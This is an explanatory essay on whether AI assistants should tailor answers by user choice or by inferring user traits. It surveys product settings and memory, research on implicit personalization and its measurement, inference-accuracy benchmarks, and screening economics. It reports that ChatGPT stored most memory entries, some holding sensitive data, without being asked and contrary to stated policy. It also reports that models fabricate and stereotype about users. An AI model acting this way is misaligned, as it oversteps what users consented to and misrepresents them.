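# User Choice Versus Inference as Grounds for Tailoring AI Assistants

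## What is the difference between letting users choose and inferring what they are?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at first gave every user the same defaults. They now change their tone, remember a user's job or diet, and pitch explanations at a level that seems right for the user. *Tailoring* means changing an assistant's behavior to suit a particular user. An assistant may do this because the user asked for it or because the system inferred something about the user.

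Suppose two people have just learned that they have atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and each asks an assistant what it means. The first has already chosen "explain simply" in the settings. The second has never touched the settings, but the assistant infers from two spelling mistakes and the lack of medical vocabulary in her message that she is poorly educated. Both receive the same answer: the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, clots can form there, a clot can cause a stroke, and a doctor may prescribe a drug to prevent clots.

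Both users get the same answer, word for word, but only the first knows why it is short and how to get a longer one. The second might be a retired physics teacher typing with one hand in a waiting room. If so, she got less detail than she wanted and no sign that a fuller answer existed, and she would probably feel insulted if she found out why. But the system might have been right about her, in which case she got an explanation she could follow at a bad moment, without having to look for a settings page or say that she finds medical writing hard.

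*Self-selection* is tailoring that follows an option the user picks or a preference the user states. *Inference* is concluding something about a user that the user did not state. An assistant can tell the user what it has inferred. *Silent tailoring* is the narrower case in which the assistant acts on an inference without telling the user.

Any of these arrangements can be judged on two counts. *Legitimacy* is whether the user has good reason to accept how the decision to tailor was made. *Robustness* is whether the tailoring still fits when users err, change or have reason to mislead. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. Six months on, the first patient has read everything she can find about her condition and wants the trial results, but she has forgotten her old setting, which still applies. Nobody has wronged her, yet the answers no longer fit. An assistant that followed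 her growing vocabulary would have adjusted its answers as she learned, without asking her.

### Selecting a model and adapting one

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, draw a distinction that resembles the one between choice and inference but differs from it. They describe "personalised alignment", which means fitting a language model's outputs to one individual instead of to a shared standard, as "adaptive not selective". In a selective arrangement, the user picks the finished model that seems closest to her community. They compare this to buying a suit off the rack, which may fit well, especially on someone of average build, while a bespoke suit fits better and can follow the wearer's more unusual wishes.

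They also write the idea as a formula. A language model writes one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the words before it, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). Personalised alignment adds the user as a condition, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user *i*.

An adaptive assistant can rely on the user's choices as well as on inference, so the distinction between selective and adaptive is not the same as the one between choice and inference. Kirk and colleagues count a model as adaptive whether it responds to things the user said outright, such as a stated preference or a rating, or to cues in the way she writes. The formula is the same whether Uᵢ holds a setting or a guess. For example, if a user writes "I have a nursing degree, skip the basics," the assistant adapts to her, but she has decided how it should do so.

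Kirk and colleagues say that explicit signals, such as ratings, engage the user in a conscious and reflective process, while implicit signals engage the user in a passive one. They argue that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a model learns traits implicitly, whereas explicit ratings do more to reinforce selection bias, the feedback loop in which a user's existing preferences amplify themselves. Explicit signals also require more effort from users, and Kirk and colleagues worry that this burden could fall hardest on minority communities, whom the defaults suit least. That is a reason to want some inference, despite the researchers' clear unease about profiling.

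### Reading a request and classifying a person

No assistant could work without inferring something. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* points out that all language models are personalized in the limited sense that they respond to each user's prompt. For example, someone who asks how to stop a bank from washing away after heavy rain means a riverbank. The assistant has to infer this because the user never said so, but it would be strange to object, since the inference concerns the meaning of a word and lapses when the conversation moves on. If the assistant wrongly assumes the user means a financial bank, she can tell at once from the answer.

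In two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a system assumes a user has a low income because of the region she lives in, or adopts an English accent because the user's internet address is in London. In both cases, the system draws a conclusion about the person, which can then shape answers on unrelated subjects. A user who gets only cheap hotel suggestions may never learn that they were based on a guess.

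*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on a user's behalf, distinguishes historical data from interaction data. Historical data is gathered before the task and defines who the user is, while interaction data is gathered during the task and determines how the system should act now. Reading a request draws mostly on interaction data, and classifying a person builds up historical data.

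The boundary is less clear than the bank example suggests. A question full of cardiology terms is good evidence that the user wants an answer in those terms, and also decent evidence that she is a doctor. A system that answers in those terms is responding to her request, but it classifies her if it records "user is a doctor" and leaves out basic safety advice a month later. The system could have matched the second patient's plain wording without inferring anything about her schooling, and its reply might have been the same.

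There are also mixed cases, where the user states a fact and the system infers a preference from it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of ChatGPT's memory, gives "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit preference, since it implies that suggestions should be local. The user said where she lives but not that she wanted local suggestions, though she very likely does.

### The range between the poles

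Most real designs fall between an explicit choice and a silent guess. Using the diagnosis question, the table lists five of them, from the one that gives users the most say to the one that gives them the least.

| Design | What happens | How the user corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Standing setting | She picked "explain simply" earlier, and it applies to every conversation | She goes back to the setting, if she remembers it |
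| Question in the conversation | The assistant asks whether she wants the short version or the clinical detail | She answers differently next time |
| Inference shown for confirmation | The assistant says that plain language seems to suit her and asks whether to keep to it | She says no, and nothing changes |
| Inferred default the user can change | The assistant simplifies, and a visible label offers the full version | She notices the label and switches |
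| Silent tailoring | The assistant simplifies and does not mention it | She has to suspect it first |

A *default* is what happens if the user chooses nothing. A user who ignores an assistant's request for confirmation keeps the ordinary answer, while one who ignores the label on an inferred default gets the system's guess, even though the evidence about the user may be the same in both cases.

An assistant's unstated guess, based on a year of conversations, could easily suit a user better than a setting she chose on her first day, so the order does not show which method fits her better. Xu and colleagues describe explicit preferences as highly informative but sparse. People tell an assistant a few things clearly and leave most things unsaid, which is why developers so often fall back on implicit preferences.

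### Style, substance and permission

What the tailoring changes also matters. *Style* covers tone, length, vocabulary and layout. *Substance* is what the answer tells the user, including any viewpoint it takes. *Permission* is what the assistant will do for this user. In the diagnosis example, using plain words changes the style. Leaving out the risk of stroke would change the substance, and declining to discuss drug doses because the user seems to be fourteen would change the permission.

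Companies mostly present the options they offer users as choices of style. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a Default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. It states that the choice does not affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. This separates style from permission adequately, but style is harder to separate from substance, as OpenAI's own sample replies show. When the question is whether a raccoon could be taught to use a tennis racket, the Efficient sample begins "Possible but limited" and the Candid sample begins "Short answer: not really". When the question is whether ants farm fungi, the Default sample mentions the antimicrobial secretions that ants use to protect their crop, and the Efficient sample omits them. That omission is harmless, but a patient who picked Efficient because she dislikes chatter has not agreed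 to receive less information about strokes. OpenAI seems aware of the problem in its finer controls, since its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the low-warmth setting as keeping the same length and completeness with a more neutral tone.

Whether choice or inference works better may depend on whether the assistant is tailoring style, substance or permissions. A wrong guess about style is usually easy to see and fix, but a wrong guess about substance is hard to see because the reader doesn't know which facts were left out. With permissions, the problem is with choice, since a user who wants something restricted has a motive to pick whichever option unlocks it. A ticked box marked "I am over 18" is therefore weak evidence of age, which is one reason OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from their behavior.

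Xu and colleagues distinguish "behavioral" preferences, about tone and manner of reasoning, from "topical" ones, about interests and factual stances. This is close to the distinction between style and substance. Behavioral preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with context. If that is right, a standing setting should continue to suit the user longer when it governs style than when it governs substance. Their scheme does not cover permission, presumably because permission is not a preference.

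### What the main assistants offer in late 2026

ChatGPT has the most elaborate menu. Besides choosing a personality, users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. As a free-text alternative, they can write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as telling ChatGPT what it should know about them and how they prefer it to respond.

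Anthropic, by contrast, is removing Claude's styles menu and its Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Users' custom styles become "skills", which they switch on and call up with a typed command. Users can instead describe the behavior they want in their account-wide instructions. They can still choose how Claude responds, but they now have to know what to ask for. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can also type in what they want the assistant to keep in mind.

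*Memory*, the stored facts about a user that an assistant brings into later conversations, has moved from choice toward inference. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. In June 2026 it rebuilt the system around that process. OpenAI says it did this because saved notes became outdated, so ChatGPT would keep treating a user as a visitor to Singapore after she had flown home.

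Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and automatically saves topics as the user chats. But according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store facts about health, race, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and after that a notice appears each time it saves one. The patient's atrial fibrillation would stay out of memory until the patient opted in. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes no such exception and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

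Google handles personal data in Gemini differently depending on its source. The Personal Intelligence feature draws on services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube, and Google asks users to opt in and pick which apps to connect. The feature is then on in every new chat until they turn it off. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that the use of past Gemini conversations stays on by default, even for someone who taps "Not now".

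All three companies let users view or delete at least some of what the assistant has stored, so the tailoring is not completely hidden. But a user can know that memory is on without knowing whether it shaped a particular answer. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, though OpenAI acknowledges that the list may not show every factor. Gemini has a more informative control, "Try without personalization", which regenerates a reply so that the user can compare the two versions.

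An assistant's stored inferences about a user can also override the user's choices. OpenAI says that a saved memory may take precedence over the personality a user has selected if the two conflict. Users ask ChatGPT to save some of these memories, and it saves others unprompted. A user who picked the Quirky personality could therefore get sober prose because of a preference that ChatGPT recorded without being asked.

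Memory settings govern only what an assistant carries from one conversation to the next. The second patient's spelling mistakes were in the message itself, and a model can respond to such cues within a single reply, leaving no record for her to inspect or delete. Her best remedy would be to instruct the assistant to answer in full detail, but she would have to suspect it was simplifying its answers before she thought to do so.

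## How do AI assistants infer user traits, and how often are they right?

The second patient's spelling mistakes can lead to a simpler answer by changing the model's internal state while it reads her message. They can also change a stored note about her, which the system retrieves in a later conversation.

Within a single conversation, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it picks the next word. Everything in the message affects the activations, including misspellings. Because the model learned from text in which certain ways of writing go together with certain kinds of reply, a misspelling changes how likely each possible next word is. It may make short words more likely, for example, even if no part of the system represents the user as poorly educated.

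Across conversations, the system records its conclusions about the user as written statements, which someone can read and check. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) divide this process into three stages. A model extracts statements about the user from past chats, such as "user is a Java developer". When a new request arrives, a model selects the relevant statements, and then it writes an answer that takes them into account.

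### Testing for an inference from the outside

Researchers use the term *implicit personalization* for when a language model infers a user's background from cues and adapts its answer. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American and means the brown ball, whereas someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white one. A model that ignored the spelling would mention both balls.

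Jin and colleagues turn this into a causal definition. A request carries a meaning, *s*, and it may also carry signs of the user's background, *b*. Implicit personalization takes place if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

while the meaning stays the same. Y is the response, and P is the probability of each possible response. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the background instead of merely observing it. This matters because British and American users also ask different questions, so a comparison of the answers they ordinarily get would mix the effect of who they are with the effect of what they asked.

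Jin and colleagues change the prompt because nobody knows exactly where a model's estimate of the user is, so it can't be set directly. They write a request in the style of one background, have GPT-4 rewrite it in the style of another while keeping the meaning, and collect responses to both versions. They repeat this for hundreds of requests. If the responses yield numbers, such as essay grades, they calculate the difference within each pair, then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average as large. If the responses are free text, they score how similar the two in each pair are and test whether the typical score falls below a set threshold.

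The method depends on rewriting prompts in another dialect, which does not always preserve the request. One essay prompt asks whether people are ever satisfied with what they have and tells the writer to use specific reasons. The African-American English version ends with "Why you say that?" and drops that instruction. A difference between the two essays could come from the dialect or from the changed task.

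Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna and Alpaca, all long out of date, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today. Their test of British and American English used 1,650 questions, half factual and half about opinions. Paired answers had a similarity of 0.83 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all seven models met the test's criterion for implicit personalization. Some of the difference between paired answers may be unrelated to the user, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently twice.

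To test essay help, one study rewrote 518 prompts from standard English tests in African-American English and in the English of a second-language learner, then had an automated scorer grade the models' essays. The study concludes that only Alpaca, a small model from 2023, wrote essays of significantly different quality depending on the dialect. But its table also lists p-values below the corrected threshold of 0.017 for GPT-4 and several others, though these gaps are smaller and differ in direction from model to model.

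In the remaining test, each prompt contained a true or false belief held by the user, followed by a question. For example, a user might say that the earth is flat and then ask whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about 89% when the user had stated a true belief and about 7 points lower when the belief was false. Llama2-70B's accuracy dropped by more than 9 points. This resembles flattery, but the flat-earther had said nothing about vaccines, so to please him the model had to infer his view of them from his belief about the earth.

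### Looking for the inference inside the model

Jin and colleagues treated the user's background as a hidden variable. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) searched for traces of this variable in the activations of five open models. The models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

In one study, GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of short conversations. The topics stayed the same within a set, but in one version each user turn contained a cue to race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby, and in another it contained neutral filler. No conversation named the group, and each ended with a request for five films. Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed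 the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed none. This may be because the models' default recommendations already resemble those they would give a white user.

Yan and colleagues then measured how far each cue had moved the activations:

signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A stands for the activations at the end of the final request, in the layers that carry the cue's effect. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the signal is the size of the change in activations relative to their size when the model receives only the request. In the groups where recommendations changed most, the signal correlated strongly with the change across conversations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. For cues associated with white users, where recommendations did not change, the correlation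 between the signal and the difference between the films' plots was at most 0.34.

The evidence does not show that a model first infers who the user is. A user who mentions Kwanzaa gives a clue about herself but also raises a topic, and a model could recommend related films just by continuing that topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations, and they do not claim that the models explicitly infer a user's identity. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model is responding to a request or classifying a person, even with access to its activations.

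Removing the signal changed the answers. In three of the models, Yan and colleagues found the direction in which a cue typically pushes the activations and subtracted the component along it while the model was writing. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while subtracting a random direction did almost nothing. They used five times the strength needed to delete the component to get these reductions, but general knowledge scores fell by at most 2.8 points. The procedure was often imprecise. In 18 attempts to remove one trait's influence while leaving another's alone, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other trait's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven.

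Yan and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt to ignore demographics. On Qwen3-8B, removing the direction from the model's activations had up to 9.2 times the effect of the instruction, and on Mistral the instruction sometimes moved the answers closer to the stereotype. This is discouraging for users, who cannot edit activations themselves. An instruction such as "answer in full detail" might work better, since it states what the user wants instead of asking the model to disregard something, but they did not test one. They also point out that removal is not always desirable, since removing the influence of age could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child.

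### What ChatGPT recorded about its users

Memory leaves more evidence than activations do, and European law lets users obtain it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT records that 80 regular users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found explicit requests for only 84 entries. The search would have missed requests that used other words, and perhaps requests in languages other than English, which 30 of the 65 users mainly wrote in. The true share of unrequested entries may therefore be somewhat lower.

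Of the entries, 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, such as names and facts about a person's economic or social identity. Data that the law specially protects, such as health and religious information, appeared in 7%, although OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Most of it concerned what users wanted, but one entry recorded a fear of failure in making career decisions.

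ChatGPT may create an entry that nobody requested by recording what the user said, without inferring anything. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in users' own words, based on how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. The figure drops to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them. Shared words are weak evidence of shared meaning, so a further check, in which GPT-4o compared each entry with the conversations, is more informative. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the entries with low ratings probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o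 did not have access to. Even so, perhaps a fifth of what ChatGPT recorded went beyond what the user had told it.

These percentages predate the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, that system includes a summary page where users can review and manage what ChatGPT remembers about them. ChatGPT now compiles memories from whole chat histories, so the share of memories that users ask for has presumably fallen further. Broader collection may also pick up more sensitive material. When Dash and colleagues ran open models that imitated ChatGPT's note-taking on far more messages than ChatGPT had taken notes on, the share of notes with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

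Some users had treated the old entries as settings. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the change disrupted what had been "a lightweight configuration layer". This is a single complaint, but it describes a real drawback of automatic summaries, which can displace choices a user has already made.

### How often the inferences are right

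A memory entry can match what a user typed and still be wrong about her. For example, someone who asks for bands like Nirvana may be buying a present for a nephew. Researchers need to know the truth about a user to judge whether an inference is right, so they usually invent users whose traits they already know.

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 people with more than 20,000 preferences between them. Users reveal most of these preferences only in passing, for example by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. The model then gets a new question from the same user. In the multiple-choice version, it picks from four reasonable replies, only one of which suits that user, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of the OpenAI models tested, all from 2025.

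| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of someone like the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same over time | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% |
| Belongs to someone else the user mentions | 17.5% |

Accuracy is about 16 points lower for users who defy a stereotype than for users who fit it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on what is typical of a group than on what the individual has said. To assign the stereotype labels, the researchers had a language model guess from a preference alone what sort of person would hold it, then compared the guess with the actual persona. "Stereotypical" here therefore means predictable to a model, which may widen the gap. Even so, such a system would be likely to misjudge a retired physics teacher who makes spelling mistakes.

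Models were least accurate when the preferences in a conversation belonged to someone other than the user. If a user asks for help with a message that a friend wrote, the model tends to attribute the friend's tastes to the user. Accuracy in these cases varied widely between models, but on average it was worse than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The models seem to have trouble interpreting the evidence rather than finding it in a long history, since accuracy did not improve significantly when Jiang and colleagues removed irrelevant material and cut the history to a quarter of its length.

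Models also draw conclusions without evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured over-inference, which includes stereotyping and fabrication, in 12 models with 150 invented personas. The rate was 44.8% for personas who fit stereotypes, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for those who went against stereotypes. All 12 models over-inferred less about personas who went against stereotypes than about those who fit them, which suggests that contrary evidence reduces over-inference a little. Most of the over-inference in every group was fabrication.

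Models make more questionable inferences about users from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract statements about users from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and paid crowdworkers to judge whether each statement made sense given the conversation. The crowdworkers found an additional 22% of the statements problematic when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The users took no part, so the crowdworkers could judge whether the conversation supported a statement but not whether the statement was true.

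GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 doubtful or rejected statements by what had gone wrong. Of these, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 20% lacked evidence, and 16% presented the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as stating that someone who asked for a fictional cover letter had five years of marketing experience.

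A system can require more evidence than one request before inferring a trait. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the earlier benchmark, built user profiles from social media activity and accepted a long-term preference only with the equivalent of 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering on a post. A chatbot that waited for that much evidence would take a long time to learn anything. Checking each statement before storing it is easier. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the crowdworkers' judgments and had the model that extracted the statements revise those the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

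### From a correct inference to a better answer

Even a true statement about a user can make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers and five models which of a user's attributes should affect the answer to a given prompt. Each crowdworker picked about 20% of the attributes, while the models picked 40% to 60%. By majority vote, the crowdworkers judged more than 60% of the models' picks irrelevant. For example, one small model, Qwen3-4B, marked "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. The models' picks agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers' did, so checking one model's picks against another's would not have exposed the problem.

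Zhang and colleagues then gave the models only the attributes that the crowdworkers had found relevant, so the models could not select the wrong ones. The crowdworkers still judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than a generic answer to the same prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but on average the crowdworkers rated their personalized answers only slightly better than the generic ones.

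Models rated personalized answers higher than crowdworkers did. Some models rated answers higher for including phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which did not affect the crowdworkers' ratings. Developers who use models as judges may therefore overestimate how much their tailoring helps. The crowdworkers are also imperfect judges, because they rated answers on behalf of strangers and agreed with each other only moderately. The person who asked might have valued an adjustment that the crowdworkers thought pointless.

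Asking users about their own experience would settle some of this, but there is little evidence on silent inference. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of how personalized models affect people, gave its models questionnaire answers and summaries of earlier conversations, and told them not to speculate further about the participants. It calls the effect of inferred traits on users "an important gap" in its findings.

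### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do better on some tests, but the improvement is uneven. *JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) tested how well 54 models infer implicit preferences from records of users' daily lives. Newer generations usually scored higher than older ones. GPT-5.4, for example, reached 62.6% and beat GPT-5. But Claude Opus fell from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored below Haiku 4.5. These percentages are not comparable with those in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, which used different questions and users.

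Over-inference shows a similar pattern, with newer models doing better but still often going beyond the evidence. For personas who fit stereotypes, *The Personalization Mirage* reports a rate of 46.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 42.2% for GPT-5.5 and 38.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's memory rose more sharply. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that between 2025 and 2026 factual recall improved from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and staying accurate as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI illustrates these tests mostly with things a user has said, such as which camera she owns or that she is a vegetarian. Remembering such statements is easier than inferring that she is a doctor, so the gains may not extend to inferred traits.

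Training a model to infer user traits can matter more than its size. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their simulated users, rewarding it for answers that suited those users. It chose the right reply 53.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that kept a short memory of each user, instead of rereading the whole history, reached 55.2%. The memory was in plain language, so a user could in principle have read and corrected it.

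Better inference may also bring more unwanted tailoring. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved only a limited part of the tasks in *PersonaMem-v3*. *PersonaMem-v3* also warns of an "over-personalization tax": as models become better at using what they know about a person, they may also use it too often, or where it is unwelcome. One example is a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in facial surgery. Adding memory modules increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

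## What does the economics of screening say about menus?

Models often misjudge users when they infer traits from small cues, but a provider can also learn about users from the options they pick. Economists have studied this method since the 1970s, mostly in markets where a seller cannot see something important about a buyer, such as her expertise, her health, or how much a better product is worth to her. They call this hidden fact the buyer's *type*. *Screening* means designing a menu so that people of different types choose different options, which reveals their types. A seller who screens well does not need to observe buyers closely or trust what they say about themselves.

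### How insurers can learn a customer's risk

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analyzed a market in which customers know their own accident risk and insurers do not. Suppose each customer has an income of $20,000 and an accident would cost her $10,000. Low-risk customers have a 10% chance of an accident, and high-risk customers 30%. Competition drives premiums down to the average payout, so insurers that could tell the two groups apart would sell full cover to low-risk customers for $1,000 and to high-risk customers for $3,000.

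Insurers that can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones cannot sell both policies, because everyone would buy the one for $1,000 and the high-risk customers' claims would exceed the premiums. A single policy at an average price fails too, because a rival could offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. That would attract the low-risk customers but not the high-risk ones, and the first insurer would keep only the customers it loses money on.

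The solution is to sell only a little cover at the low rate of 10 cents per dollar. How little depends on how much customers dislike risk. If their utility is the logarithm of their income, a common assumption, the cheap policy in this example can pay out no more than about $2,150. High-risk customers then prefer full cover for $3,000, and low-risk customers take the cheap policy. Both policies break even, and the insurer learns each customer's risk from her choice.

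Low-risk customers lose out under this arrangement. They would buy full cover at a price that matched their risk, but no insurer can afford to offer it. High-risk customers gain nothing, since they would get the same policy if low-risk customers did not exist. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers admitted their risk, some people would be better off and nobody worse off. An insurer that could infer risk accurately would get the same result without any admissions. In this market, then, inference would free low-risk customers from a restriction that exists only because high-risk customers might pose as them.

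Sorting customers this way can also fail. If high-risk customers are rare enough, a rival can attract both groups with one generous policy, but a policy that serves both groups cannot last either, so the market has no stable set of policies.

### The conditions a menu must meet

The insurance menu works because it satisfies two conditions, which are easier to write down for a product that varies in quality. Let θ be a buyer's type, q the quality she gets and p the price she pays, and suppose her utility is θq − p. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022), in *Screening with Persuasion*, use this standard setup. Write q(θ) and p(θ) for the quality and price of the option meant for type θ. The *participation constraint* is that every type does at least as well by buying as by walking away:

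θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ 0

The *incentive constraint* is that no type would do better with an option meant for another type, θ′:

θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ θq(θ′) − p(θ′)

A menu that satisfies the incentive constraint is *incentive compatible*, meaning that each type of buyer does best by taking the option meant for that type. Unlike inference, such a menu is robust to buyers who are willing to mislead the seller. They still pick the right option, because any other would leave them worse off.

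A seller can build such a menu only if types differ in the right way. The *single-crossing condition* requires higher types to value an extra unit of quality more than lower types do, whatever quality they already have. In symbols, where u is utility:

∂²u / ∂θ∂q > 0

For u = θq − p, this derivative is 1, so the condition holds. The name comes from a graph with quality on one axis and price on the other. A curve joining all the options that a buyer finds equally good has slope θ, so it is steeper for higher types, and the curves of two different types cross only once. Near the crossing point, the seller can always find an option that one type prefers and the other does not. The incentive constraints also determine who gets the better product. If θ_H is the higher type and θ_L the lower, adding their two constraints together cancels out the prices and leaves

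(θ_H − θ_L)(q_H − q_L) ≥ 0

so the higher type never gets the lower quality.

In the insurance market, cover plays the role of quality. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's formula, a low-risk customer would need almost four times as much extra income after an accident as a high-risk customer with the same policy to be willing to pay another dollar in premium. This difference lets insurers separate the two groups. If both groups valued cover equally, offering them a choice of policies would reveal nothing about their risk. Similarly, an assistant's provider could not find out which users are doctors by selling clinical detail if doctors and patients would pay the same for it.

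A designer can't escape these constraints by replacing the menu with a more complicated procedure, such as an auction, a quiz or several rounds of bargaining. According to the *revelation principle*, the designer can produce any outcome that such a procedure produces when people act in their own interest by instead asking people their type and making honesty their best policy. The designer can work out what each type would do in the original procedure, then offer to take those steps on a person's behalf once she reports her type. If she lies, the designer takes the steps that another type would choose. She could have taken those steps herself in the original procedure and had no reason to, so she has no reason to lie now.

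In this theory, picking from a menu and honestly answering a question therefore lead to the same outcome. If the incentive constraints force low-risk customers to accept partial cover, a better questionnaire can't get them full cover. But the equivalence holds only if the designer keeps its promise about how it will use the answer. Economic models of AI pricing usually assume this. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), for example, the seller commits in advance to what each reported type will receive and pay. A user who suspects that an assistant will later use her answer against her has a reason to answer differently.

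### Tags and burdens

Governments face a similar problem when they want to help people in need but cannot tell who they are. In 1978 the economist George Akerlof proposed *tagging*, which does not rely on choice but treats people according to an observed characteristic that correlates with their type. *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009), a later printing of his paper, gives age, employment status and being a female head of household as examples. Groups with these tags are needy on average, though not every member is.

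Tags make support cheaper. Suppose a government wants to guarantee a payment equal to 40% of average income. If it pays everyone, it needs a flat tax of 40%. If a tenth of the population has the tag and only they receive the payment, a flat tax of 4% is enough, assuming people's earnings stay the same. Akerlof argues that tagging lets a government pay generous support while leaving people with a strong incentive to work.

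An assistant that simplifies its answer because of two spelling mistakes is tagging the user. It can do this without her cooperation, but it misclassifies anyone who differs from their group's average, including the retired physics teacher. Leach (2003), in *Redistributing Income through Tagging and Targeting*, adds that tags are characteristics people cannot manipulate. Spelling fails that standard because anyone can misspell a word on purpose.

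People care about more than a tag's accuracy. The economist Weinzierl notes that US policy rejects tags based on gender, race and height but accepts one for blindness, even though under standard theory any characteristic that predicts earning ability should be used. He explains the pattern by adding a principle of equal sacrifice to the usual goal of maximizing total welfare.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, took the opposite approach and had people sort themselves. In their example, A earns a wage of 2 and B earns a wage of 1, and the government wants to tax A to support B. It can see total earnings but not wages, so A could work less and pose as B. If recipients may earn as much as they like, B earns 4.375, and the government can transfer at most 1.25 before A would be better off posing. If it supports only people who earn 3.6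 or less, it can raise the transfer to 1.575, and B ends up better off despite the restriction. The limit hurts B little because it is close to what B would have earned anyway, but A would have to give up about two thirds of his earnings to qualify.

A pure burden, which Nichols and Zeckhauser call an "ordeal", can also screen applicants. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of utility to one applicant and 10 to another. If the tedium of applying reduces each applicant's utility by 11 units, the second will not apply and the first will still gain 89. The tedium itself benefits nobody, but it separates the two applicants without an official having to judge either of them.

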